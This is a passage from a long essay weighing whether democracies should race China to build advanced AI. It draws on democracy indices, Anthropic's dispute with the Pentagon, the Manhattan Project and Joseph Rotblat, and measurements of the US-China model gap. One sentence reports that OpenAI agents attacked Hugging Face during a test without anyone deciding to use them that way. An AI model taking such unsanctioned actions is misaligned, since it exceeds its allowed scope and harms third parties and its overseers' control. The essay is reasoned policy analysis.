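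In a related criticism, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that experts who believe democracy is declining worldwide give lower scores to the countries they know. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested this on 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88% of whom thought global democracy had declined over the past decade. They asked roughly half the experts to think about the global trend before judging the trend in their own country. This had little effect on those judgments, although it did make the experts more pessimistic about the quality of local restaurants. Their average judgment of their own country was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.35 for the other experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

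The experiment is mildly reassuring, but several of its authors work on V-Dem, and only about a fifth of the project's experts took part. It also tested the effect of pessimism about the world, not dislike of a particular president.

V-Dem's leaders disagree about how to present the results. In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, four of the project's five principal investigators object to its "inflated language" and to the arbitrary cut-off points between types of regime. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy by falling below one of those cut-offs. But the four defend the data and call the American decline "the big story" of the year. It is reasonable to conclude that checks on the president weakened substantially in 2025 and that the country remained far more democratic than China.

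### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 tested who decides what a democracy's army may do with AI. Anthropic was willing to work for the state. It had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and, as The Decoder noted, a partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the immigration authorities track migrants. But Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

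The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Officials said they didn't intend to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out, but that a supplier couldn't dictate terms to the military. Amodei publicly refused to give way in February. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

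Both sides had a point. American voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and it would be strange to call a country democratic if a company's chief executive could overrule its elected government on military policy. But the law is a poor limit on technology that lawmakers never imagined. Amodei had pointed out in January that it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation people hold in public. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out which citizens were disloyal.

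Congress is the obvious body to set the limits, and Amodei says he would support legislation or even a constitutional amendment. But Congress's V-Dem score has fallen further than any other institution's.

Within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. A government with several suppliers can punish one and turn to another. Competition between AI companies therefore seems to do more to stop a single company from dominating the country than to stop the government from misusing AI.

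### People with no vote in the winning country

Even a healthy American democracy would be accountable only to Americans. Some political philosophers hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin has argued that this principle would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything, which few people would accept. But foreigners have an unusually strong claim in this case, because AI that could dominate every other country, or kill everyone, affects them as much as it affects the citizens of the country that builds it.

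People in other countries would have reason to object even if the winner treated them well. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never does so. By this standard, Brazilians would lose some of their freedom as soon as the United States could overpower Brazil whenever it liked. Amodei says that if one country's military controlled a "country of geniuses" and others had nothing like it, a conflict would resemble a war between humans and mice. People in the weaker countries would then have little reason to care whether the stronger one held elections.

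Elections at home have often failed to protect people abroad. Britain and France elected their parliaments while ruling vast colonies where most people had no say in those parliaments. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay criticising Amodei, argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers is reckless and only international cooperation can make AI serve humanity.

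A defender of racing can reply that many foreigners would still prefer America to win, and people in Taiwan have an obvious reason to. An international body also wouldn't necessarily give everyone a voice. By V-Dem's count, 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, and their governments would speak for them. Chinese citizens, for example, would be represented by a Communist Party they can't vote out, just as they can't vote out an American president.

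This reply works as a comparison between two possible winners, but foreigners still wouldn't have consented to American dominance. The coalition of democracies that Amodei hopes for would at least give more countries some influence over how AI is used. Foreigners' objection is strongest against any arrangement that lets one state dominate the rest, so it supports a balance of power or an agreement, if either is possible.

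### Why a damaged democracy might still be better

The best defence of the democratic side is that democracies correct their mistakes better. Newspapers can expose an abuse, courts can order the government to stop it, and voters can replace the people responsible. China's leaders can change course too, but nobody outside the Party can force them to.

The recent record gives this defence some support. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free throughout two decades of global decline in freedom. According to Nord and colleagues, countries have reversed about 70% of recent episodes of democratic decline, often around the end of the first electoral cycle. In Poland, for example, voters removed a government that had weakened the courts and the press, although its successor has struggled to undo all the damage. In the United States, four federal judges ruled against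 Trump's orders targeting law firms that had represented his opponents.

Someone who thinks very badly of the rival could have serious doubts about American democracy and still favour racing. In the earlier worked example, racing was the better policy if life under the rival was worth less than about 0.53. If there is a 25% chance that a winning democracy turns into a regime as bad as the rival's, that threshold falls to about 0.46, and if the chance is 50%, it falls to about 0.36. These figures assume that racing doesn't itself make a takeover more likely. If it does, by encouraging secrecy and concentrating power, the threshold falls further.

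The 70% figure is a limited guide here because those recoveries happened in countries whose rulers still needed people to obey them. A small group could ignore an election result if it could govern and fight using machines that obeyed only its members.

The defence would fail completely only if such a group gained that ability without courts or voters noticing, or before they could stop it, and if its opponents lacked AI good enough to resist. In that case, the difference between an American victory and a Chinese one would depend mostly on the characters of the few people in control, and a history of free elections would be only weak evidence of what those people were like.

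## The Manhattan Project and Joseph Rotblat's departure

During the Second World War, the United States built the atomic bomb largely because scientists feared Nazi Germany would build one first. The country remained a democracy, but its voters knew nothing about the Manhattan Project, and President Roosevelt never told his last vice-president, Harry Truman. Some people who want America to win the AI race now treat the project as a model. When the US Department of Energy called for a "new Manhattan Project" for AI, the Common Dreams article *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* replied that the original was a cautionary tale.

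### The fear of a German bomb

In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms could split. Physicists in several countries soon realised that a chain reaction of splitting atoms might release enormous energy. That August, Albert Einstein signed the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939), which he had prepared with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee. He told President Roosevelt that a chain reaction was almost certainly achievable and that a bomb was conceivable, though much less certain. He thought a bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but that it could be too heavy for an aeroplane.

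Einstein asked for research money, a supply of uranium ore and an official to keep in touch with the physicists. He didn't ask Roosevelt to build a bomb, and his evidence about Germany was slight. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and a senior official's son worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. Roosevelt thought the aim was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up", according to an adviser whom the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

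Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked out in February 1939 that a chain reaction might make a bomb. As he recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he thought scientists shouldn't make such weapons and tried to forget the idea, but he worried that German scientists would have fewer scruples. In August he asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice. Wertenstein found nothing wrong with the calculations. He said he wouldn't do the work himself, but that Rotblat had to follow his own conscience.

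Rotblat caught one of the last trains through Germany on his way back to Liverpool, where he had a research post. Two days later the war began, and Germany overran Poland within weeks. This convinced him that the Allies needed a bomb to make sure that nobody used one. He reasoned that if Hitler had a bomb, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it. Rotblat took the idea to James Chadwick, who ran the Liverpool laboratory.

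Two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, reached the same conclusion independently. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (March 1940), they wrote that a few pounds of separated uranium could destroy the centre of a big city, and that no shelter could protect people on a large scale. They argued that the best reply to a German bomb would be a counter-threat with a similar one. Separating the uranium would take several months even if all went well, so it would be too late to begin once Germany was known to have the weapon. They concluded that Britain should start at once, even if it never meant to attack anyone.

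This was a lesser-evil argument with a modest conclusion. Frisch and Peierls thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians. They admitted that they had no information about a German project, and that perhaps nobody in Germany had had the idea. They warned that a separation plant might be too small to attract attention, so failing to find one would prove little. But they suggested ways to check, such as watching Germany's uranium purchases and finding out what its leading expert on separation was doing.

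### Germany decides against a bomb

Germany had started first. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* (Park, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) notes that German research was under way by April 1939, and that until 1942 the Americans mostly thought they were catching up. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), his armaments chief and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. That same month, Roosevelt approved a full production programme.

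It is less clear how close Germany could have come if it had tried. The Velvet Rocket's *The Nazi Nuclear Program* (2009) says Germany had the scientists and resources, but its leaders never made a serious attempt. The new technical evidence suggests Germany also lacked some of the resources. Park and colleagues studied the last German reactor experiment, which Werner Heisenberg's team built in a village in south-western Germany in April 1945. Heisenberg later claimed a relatively small amount of extra uranium would probably have made it work.

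The researchers examined surviving uranium cubes, reconstructed the other materials from wartime documents, and simulated Heisenberg's reactor. Each generation of neutrons produced only about 94% as many in the next, and a working reactor needs at least 100%. He would have needed about twice as much uranium and 2.2 times as much heavy water, which slows the neutrons down. That was about 1.2 times all the uranium and 1.8 times all the heavy water that Germany had. German graphite, the obvious substitute for heavy water, was too impure. These findings don't strictly rule out the bomb that Frisch and Peierls described, which needs separated uranium and no reactor, but Germany never built the huge plants needed to separate the uranium.

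The Allies knew very little of this, and many people believed that Germany was up to two years ahead. In June 1943, a year after Hitler's decision, Roosevelt's science adviser Vannevar Bush told him that they didn't really know how the Germans were doing and still worried about being behind. The Americans planned as if Germany's physicists could call on all of its factories because, in a phrase the Nuclear Museum quotes, "any other assumption would have been unsound and dangerous." That rule is reasonable in wartime, but people who follow it won't lower their estimate of the enemy just because they have found no evidence of progress.

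The British may have had better information. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) says that by the summer of 1942 they knew from an informant in Norway that heavy water was going to just two addresses in Germany, which suggested small-scale research, and that they didn't share this with the Americans. This alone probably couldn't have prevented the Manhattan Project. A uranium bomb doesn't require heavy water, so the shipments couldn't show whether Germany had a separation plant elsewhere.

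General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence unit called the Alsos mission into Europe behind the Allied armies. In November 1944 it captured scientists' papers in Strasbourg. From these papers, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. Germany had given up on building one more than two years earlier.

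### The target moves to Japan

By then American planners had been considering a different target, Japan, for some time. *"Always" the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) describes a meeting on 5 May 1943 at which the committee overseeing the project discussed where to drop the first bomb. Its members generally favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. If the bomb failed to explode there, it would sink in deep water, and they thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn anything from it. Later that year the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb, which the US had never intended to use in Europe. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration".

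In April 1945 Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". That was probably an exaggeration, because the discussion about Truk was speculative and Groves later recalled Roosevelt asking in December 1944 whether the bomb could be ready for use against Germany. But the scientists did not know that anyone had discussed Japan so early. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, told Makhijani fifty years later that he was amazed. Until Germany surrendered, he and his colleagues had believed it was the first target.

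The scientists and the officials had different reasons for building the bomb. Rotblat wanted to deter a German attack. Bush had told Roosevelt in March 1942 that using the bomb successfully might decide the war, although he also warned of the danger if the enemy got one first. Once Germany was no longer a rival for the bomb, the scientists lost their main reason for building it, but the officials could still hope it would decide the war.

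### Rotblat at Los Alamos

Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944 with the British team. He saw at once how much work a bomb required. He thought that if the Americans needed so long with their industry intact, the Germans were very unlikely to build one while losing a war. He stayed for most of the year anyway because he couldn't be sure they hadn't found a shortcut.

In a 1989 interview with the historian Martin Sherwin, published by the Nuclear Museum as *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Rotblat recalled Chadwick telling him that the Germans were building strange structures on the coasts of Normandy and Belgium. Intelligence officers suspected the Germans meant to bombard London with radioactive material. Chadwick asked Rotblat to work out whether this was possible, and Rotblat concluded that the Germans couldn't make enough of the material.

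In March 1944 Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living. According to Rotblat's 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", which the Nuclear Museum excerpts as *Rotblat Account*, Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then America's ally, and thousands of its soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. Rotblat felt this was a betrayal but was too stunned to reply.

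The exact wording of Groves's remark matters, and Rotblat's memory of it varied. In the essay, he recalled Groves saying that subduing the Soviets was "the real purpose" of the bomb, though he added that he might not have the exact words. In the interview with Sherwin, he recalled it as "one purpose". There is no record from the time to compare, because Rotblat told nobody at Los Alamos about the remark, except possibly one colleague. But Groves told the 1954 hearing on Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start, so Rotblat probably remembered the substance correctly.

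The Danish physicist Niels Bohr added to Rotblat's unease. Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to listen to the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West. Rotblat had been thinking only about Germany and had never considered what the bomb would do to the world after the war.

Rotblat finally decided to leave when Chadwick came to Los Alamos late in 1944 and told him that, according to intelligence, the Germans weren't working on a bomb. The date of this conversation is uncertain. Rotblat told Sherwin that it took place in October, before the discovery at Strasbourg, and stuck to that date when Sherwin questioned it. In The New York Review of Books, a writer who had corresponded with Rotblat traced the news to Alsos, which would put the conversation a little later. Rotblat was consistent about his reason, and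 in e-mails shortly before his death he again said that he left because of the news about Germany, not because of Groves's remark.

### How he left

Chadwick was unhappy about the request and went to see the head of security at Los Alamos. He learned that security had a thick file on Rotblat, containing a claim that Rotblat planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-occupied Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb.

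Rotblat said there was "a grain of truth" in the file. He had been visiting a woman in Santa Fe to help her with some trouble unrelated to the project. Chadwick had given him permission, but the visits broke a security rule. The agents had also invented conversations, and Rotblat could show that he had been somewhere else on the dates they gave. The security chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, officials threatened to arrest him if he did.

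Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on a partly true cover story that Rotblat was leaving because he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom he had left in Poland. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York and was never recovered. In March 1945 he heard from his brother-in-law that the Nazis had murdered Tola at the Belzec extermination camp, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*.

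Rotblat didn't publish his account for four decades. He told Sherwin that he hadn't wanted to talk about it and wrote the essay only after an editor pressed him. His biographer Andrew Brown thinks the departure was "far more complicated" than the essay suggests, "but no less noble". *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) quotes Chadwick on the "very obvious advantages" for British physics of having Rotblat back in Liverpool, where he was soon rebuilding the department. So Rotblat had other reasons to go home, and others had reasons to want him there, but neither fact shows that he lied about his conscience.

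Rotblat is often described as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Holdren (2005), in *Retrospective*, states this as fact, whereas The New York Review of Books adds "as far as I know". The caution is sensible, because if security officers made anyone else leave with a cover story, historians might never have found out. A few physicists had already refused to join, including Lise Meitner, who helped explain nuclear fission, and Franco Rasetti. Rotblat seems to be the only scientist known to have quit because the German threat had collapsed.

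Rotblat's departure probably had almost no effect on the bomb. Glover argued that refusing to do weapons work can influence other scientists, but they have to know about the refusal. Rotblat's colleagues thought he was going home because of his wife.

### The protests of 1945

Germany surrendered in May 1945, but work on the bomb continued. By then the project had become difficult to stop, because officials had a political reason to show results as well as a military one. It had taken a huge share of the country's scarce wartime resources, and members of Congress wanted to know why. A War Department official joked that nobody would investigate the project if it succeeded, and that investigators would look at nothing else if it failed. James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization and later became Truman's secretary of state, had warned Roosevelt in March that a failure would bring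 "relentless investigation and criticism".

Some scientists objected to how the government planned to use the bomb. In June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent a report to Washington. The Franck Report argued that America couldn't keep its lead for long through secrecy, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. It suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

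In July, Szilard organised a petition to Truman, which about 70 scientists signed. They wrote that they had feared a German atomic attack, but that Germany's defeat had removed the danger. They asked him not to use the bomb unless he had told Japan the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused to surrender. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* reports that both appeals went unheeded. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

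Neither group asked the government to abandon the bomb. Their members had helped build it and were now trying to influence its use. Franck's group feared that using it would start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Many historians have since argued that intimidating Moscow was one purpose of the bombing, although they still disagree about how strong that motive was. In six years, the bomb's purpose had changed from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, and it was starting to include pressuring the Soviet Union.

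Rotblat eventually rejected even his reason for joining. In 1985 he wrote that deterrence "would not have worked with a psychopath like Hitler", as quoted in Physics World. If he was right, getting a bomb first might not have prevented the evil he feared. It might still have let the Allies defeat Germany before Germany finished its own bomb, but only by using the weapon, which Rotblat had hoped to avoid.

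### The case for those who stayed

Rotblat gave several explanations for why his colleagues didn't follow him. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were correct. These scientists thought the argument about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

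This is one man's view of people he had disagreed with, and it leaves out the important fact that most of them didn't know what he knew. He heard about Germany early because he was close to Chadwick, who saw secret intelligence. Sherwin told him that Los Alamos didn't learn what Alsos had found until much later, and Rotblat wasn't allowed to tell his colleagues before he left. It's unfair to blame people for failing to act on information that their security officers kept from them.

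The war with Japan was also a serious reason to continue, because it was killing large numbers of soldiers and civilians, and a scientist in early 1945 could reasonably think that a new weapon would end it sooner. This is also a lesser-evil justification, but the evil is a continuing war rather than a German bomb, and the act is using the weapon rather than holding it as a deterrent. Building a bomb to deter a German one didn't require anyone to destroy a city. Someone who had joined for deterrence needed to think again about whether to help make a bomb for use against Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

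People who stayed could also argue that they had more influence inside. Franck and Szilard could write to the government as experts who had helped to create the weapon, whereas Rotblat had gone home and couldn't explain why he had left. Franck and Szilard didn't change the decision, but that doesn't show they were wrong to try. Nobody could make the physics secret again, either. If the Soviet Union was going to build a bomb anyway, a scientist might have preferred America to have it first, although this repeated the original argument with a new rival.

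In a 1945 farewell speech quoted in Mental Floss' *I Will Have Nothing to Do with a Bomb!*, Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, gave a different defence: "If you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing." He believed it was good to find out how the world works, and to give mankind the greatest possible power to control it. This may be an honest description of how many of the project's scientists felt, but it is too broad as a justification, because it would apply to any discovery, however dangerous, even if Germany had never existed.

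### How far AI resembles the bomb

The Manhattan Project began during a war, when Germany had already conquered much of Europe and no agreement with Hitler would have been worth anything. The United States and China are at peace and can negotiate, so it is harder to claim that racing is the only option. But in a commercial and political rivalry, scientists may never have an obvious date on which to ask whether they should continue, as the Manhattan Project's scientists did when Germany surrendered.

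There is also much less doubt today that the rival exists. In 1942 the Americans were racing a German bomb programme that never grew beyond research. Chinese companies are plainly building powerful AI and selling it worldwide. If Americans are now making a similar mistake, it must be about how fast those companies are moving or what the Chinese government wants from them.

Atomic bombs and AI differ most in how they can go wrong. Frisch and Peierls correctly explained that uranium below a certain critical size was "absolutely safe", so people could handle and store the parts of a bomb without setting it off. A government could then keep the finished weapon as a threat and never use it. Nobody knows of a similar threshold for AI. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, without anyone having decided to use them as a weapon.

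The project's physicists briefly worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a catastrophe for both sides, but they could calculate in advance that it wouldn't. AI developers have no comparable calculation for loss of control. Rotblat's original justification, that one can build something dangerous purely to make sure nobody uses it, is therefore much weaker for AI than it was for the bomb.

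Secrecy made the scientists' mistakes harder to correct. Groves divided up information so that people knew little beyond their own work, and those who were building the bomb to stop Germany didn't know that the planners were discussing Japan. Today's leading AI companies sell their products openly, and their employees can compare Chinese models with their own. An engineer who thinks the race is unnecessary can resign and say so in public. But publicity can also mislead. Missy Cummings, an AI expert cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI and frighten others into chasing abilities that nobody has.

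Public AI companies may also be harder to stop than the Manhattan Project, which had a single customer that could have cancelled it. They have investors to repay and many paying users, and would still have both if China gave up. Their managers might sincerely cite China as a reason to hurry and still have plenty of other reasons to continue.

### What a single case can support

Critics of racing cite this history because the Allies overestimated Germany's progress and kept working on the bomb after the original reason for it had gone.

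The overestimate is well documented, and another followed in the late 1950s, when American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that it had four, against about forty American ones. But the Americans have also underestimated a rival. Houghton, in a study of American atomic intelligence, points out that the first Soviet bomb arrived almost four years earlier than US experts expected. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviets. These cases show that governments are often wrong about their rivals, but there are too few cases to show that a rival is usually further behind than it seems.

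The overestimate also doesn't show that the scientists were wrong to begin. A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article warning against false races says they were "surely right" to press for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. Even a modest chance that Hitler alone would have atomic weapons was a good reason to act. But the scientists needed an earlier and more determined effort to find out whether they were really in a race. The United States approved full production in June 1942 but didn't launch Alsos until 1943.

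The evidence that the work continued after its reason had disappeared is stronger in some ways, because many scientists had said clearly why they were building the bomb, and almost none of them are known to have left when that reason no longer held. But the lesson applies more to the scientists than to the government, because Bush and Roosevelt had always wanted to win the war as well as deter Germany, and in 1945 they still had a war to win. The closest equivalent today would be an engineer who joins an AI company only because of China, while the company has several other reasons for building AI. If the threat from China faded, the engineer would have to notice, and then decide whether to leave a project that would continue anyway.

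At the end of his essay, Rotblat wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation, because moral ideas "seem to get thrown overboard once military action starts". He thought it was most important to prevent such a situation from arising.

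## How capable the rival is and what it is aiming for

Chinese AI companies sell their models to the public and often let anyone download them, so outsiders can test them. Americans in 1943 had to guess how far Germany had got with the bomb. Being able to test the models makes it easier to check the third premise of the argument for racing, that the rival will build advanced AI if the democracy holds back. But tests only show what Chinese developers can build, and the premise also depends on what they and their government want.

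### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions and tasks) into a single score. Every model with the top score since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The comparison only covers models up to December 2025.

In May 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, reached a similar figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI gives AI models the same questions and uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each model is and how hard each question is. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it had matched models that were two months old.

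A few of CAISI's results suggest why the two answers differ so much:

| Test | GPT-5.5 (American) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The models score similarly on mathematics and science, where the best ones are near the maximum. DeepSeek is far behind on the puzzles and the software rewriting, which CAISI tested with non-public questions. CAISI is part of the US government, which would like America to be ahead, but it committed to its set of tests in advance.

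Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a more alarming result. It found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the remaining difference at 2.7%. This may also be because the best models already score close to the maximum on the tests, in which case a difference that small can still represent months of progress.

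The argument started again in July, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ranked it behind only two American models. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute responded with a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI".

A week after Kimi K3's release, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts, so it could still do harm. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind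 of break-in, while the best American models did so in about half the cases. A country can therefore be nearly level on a general ranking but well behind in hacking, Anthropic's main example of why being first matters.

The size of the gap also depends on how people measure it. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. An analyst can measure the gap from the American model just above it or just below it, or fit smooth lines through both countries' results. In Epoch's figures, for example, the best downloadable models, which are now mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or eight points on the index. Eight points would be about seven months at Epoch's long-run rate of 14 points a year.

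All these comparisons use released models. In the forum exchange *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant estimated from public releases that the gap was under two months. Another replied that Anthropic was already running Claude Mythos Preview internally in February, two months before selected partners got it, and that this alone made the true gap about six months.

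The gap probably narrowed during the first part of 2026. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had matched an American one within 93 days, though it was still 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models on Artificial Analysis's index. Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the overall gap, though three or ten would not be very surprising.

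### Chips

America's advantage in chips is much larger. The analysis that Anthropic cited in May projects that Huawei's output of processing power will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. Anthropic also cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if the US government tightened its export controls. Anthropic was lobbying for tighter controls, but Epoch's figures also show a large American lead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

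Scott Alexander estimates in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years, but the measured lead in models is shorter. Anthropic says this is because Chinese companies get American chips and model outputs by other routes. Some of this is well documented. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, and US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Other Chinese companies rented American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which was legal because the controls covered chip sales but not remote use.

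The US government closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), which runs export controls, said its new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips need a licence if they go into data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

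A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported the first signs of an effect. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely, which has not happened. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but may now delay it until early 2027 or later. These reports come from unnamed people. That week Z.ai also released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. Still, delays like these would lengthen America's lead.

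### How copying shortens a lead

Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was delayed by problems with chips and, according to one of the paper's sources, by American companies' improving defences against distillation. This is useful evidence that copying matters, because it comes from someone familiar with a Chinese company's plans, whereas American companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate how much their rivals copy.

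Because of copying, whoever builds a dangerous capability first has it to themselves for only a short time. In October, Epoch's Mantell and Stewart (2026) judged in *The Epoch Brief* that the best downloadable model matched the cybersecurity abilities of the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that another Z.ai model, GLM 5.3, had broken into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It developed the attacks by analyzing security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. A democracy that races to get such a tool first should expect its rivals, and many criminals, to have something similar within a year.

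But distillation is a poor way to overtake a competitor. A company that trains on a better model's answers can approach that model's level, but to go further it has to do its own research, and Chinese companies would have to do that with far fewer chips. Nobody has measured how fast Chinese companies would progress if American companies stopped, though Gan and niplav both assumed a considerable delay in the models described earlier.

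### What China's leaders seem to want

Chinese official documents mostly treat AI as a way to make the economy more productive. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets under its "AI+" initiative for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country could meet these adoption targets with models some way behind the best.

In *Shooting the Suns* (2026), the China specialist Nicholas Bequelin thinks talk of a "race" obscures what shapes China's approach to AI, which is its experience of modernisation and the Party's need to control a huge and fast-changing society. When Deng Xiaoping came to power in 1978, he made science and technology central to his plan to modernise farming, industry and defence. Over the next four decades the economy grew about a hundredfold.

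Alexander calls China's strategy "fast follow". In his account, the Chinese government expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it accepts being a year or two behind on models and concentrates on putting AI into robots, drones and factories. He argues that leaders who believed in superintelligence wouldn't be so relaxed about being behind, because an American superintelligence would make an advantage in drones seem minor.

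The obvious problem with this inference is that China is behind partly because it can't get enough chips, so its leaders may be adapting to a gap they want to close. Anthropic says that Beijing's big chipmaking programmes began years before the export controls, and that Chinese military planners see AI as the means to catch up with and then surpass the American armed forces. China's leaders could also want both AI in every factory and the best AI in the world.

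Some of the companies are openly more ambitious than the government. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told its cloud conference in September 2025 that artificial general intelligence was only a starting point, and that the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Alexander says that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence, but he makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek. Executives say such things to impress investors and recruits, but so do executives in California, and people take their statements as evidence of intent. Official views may also be changing, since the Party journal Qiushi warned in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

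The evidence supports part of the third premise. China will almost certainly keep building more capable AI whatever America does, because its companies want to and its government wants the economic benefits. There is much less evidence that its leaders are racing to build superintelligence, or that they would start if America slowed down. A defender of racing can fairly reply that intentions change faster than capabilities, and that a government which saw superintelligence within reach might well pursue it. That possibility is a stronger reason to keep the ability to respond than to act as though the Chinese government had already made that choice.

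### Ahead in models, behind in factories

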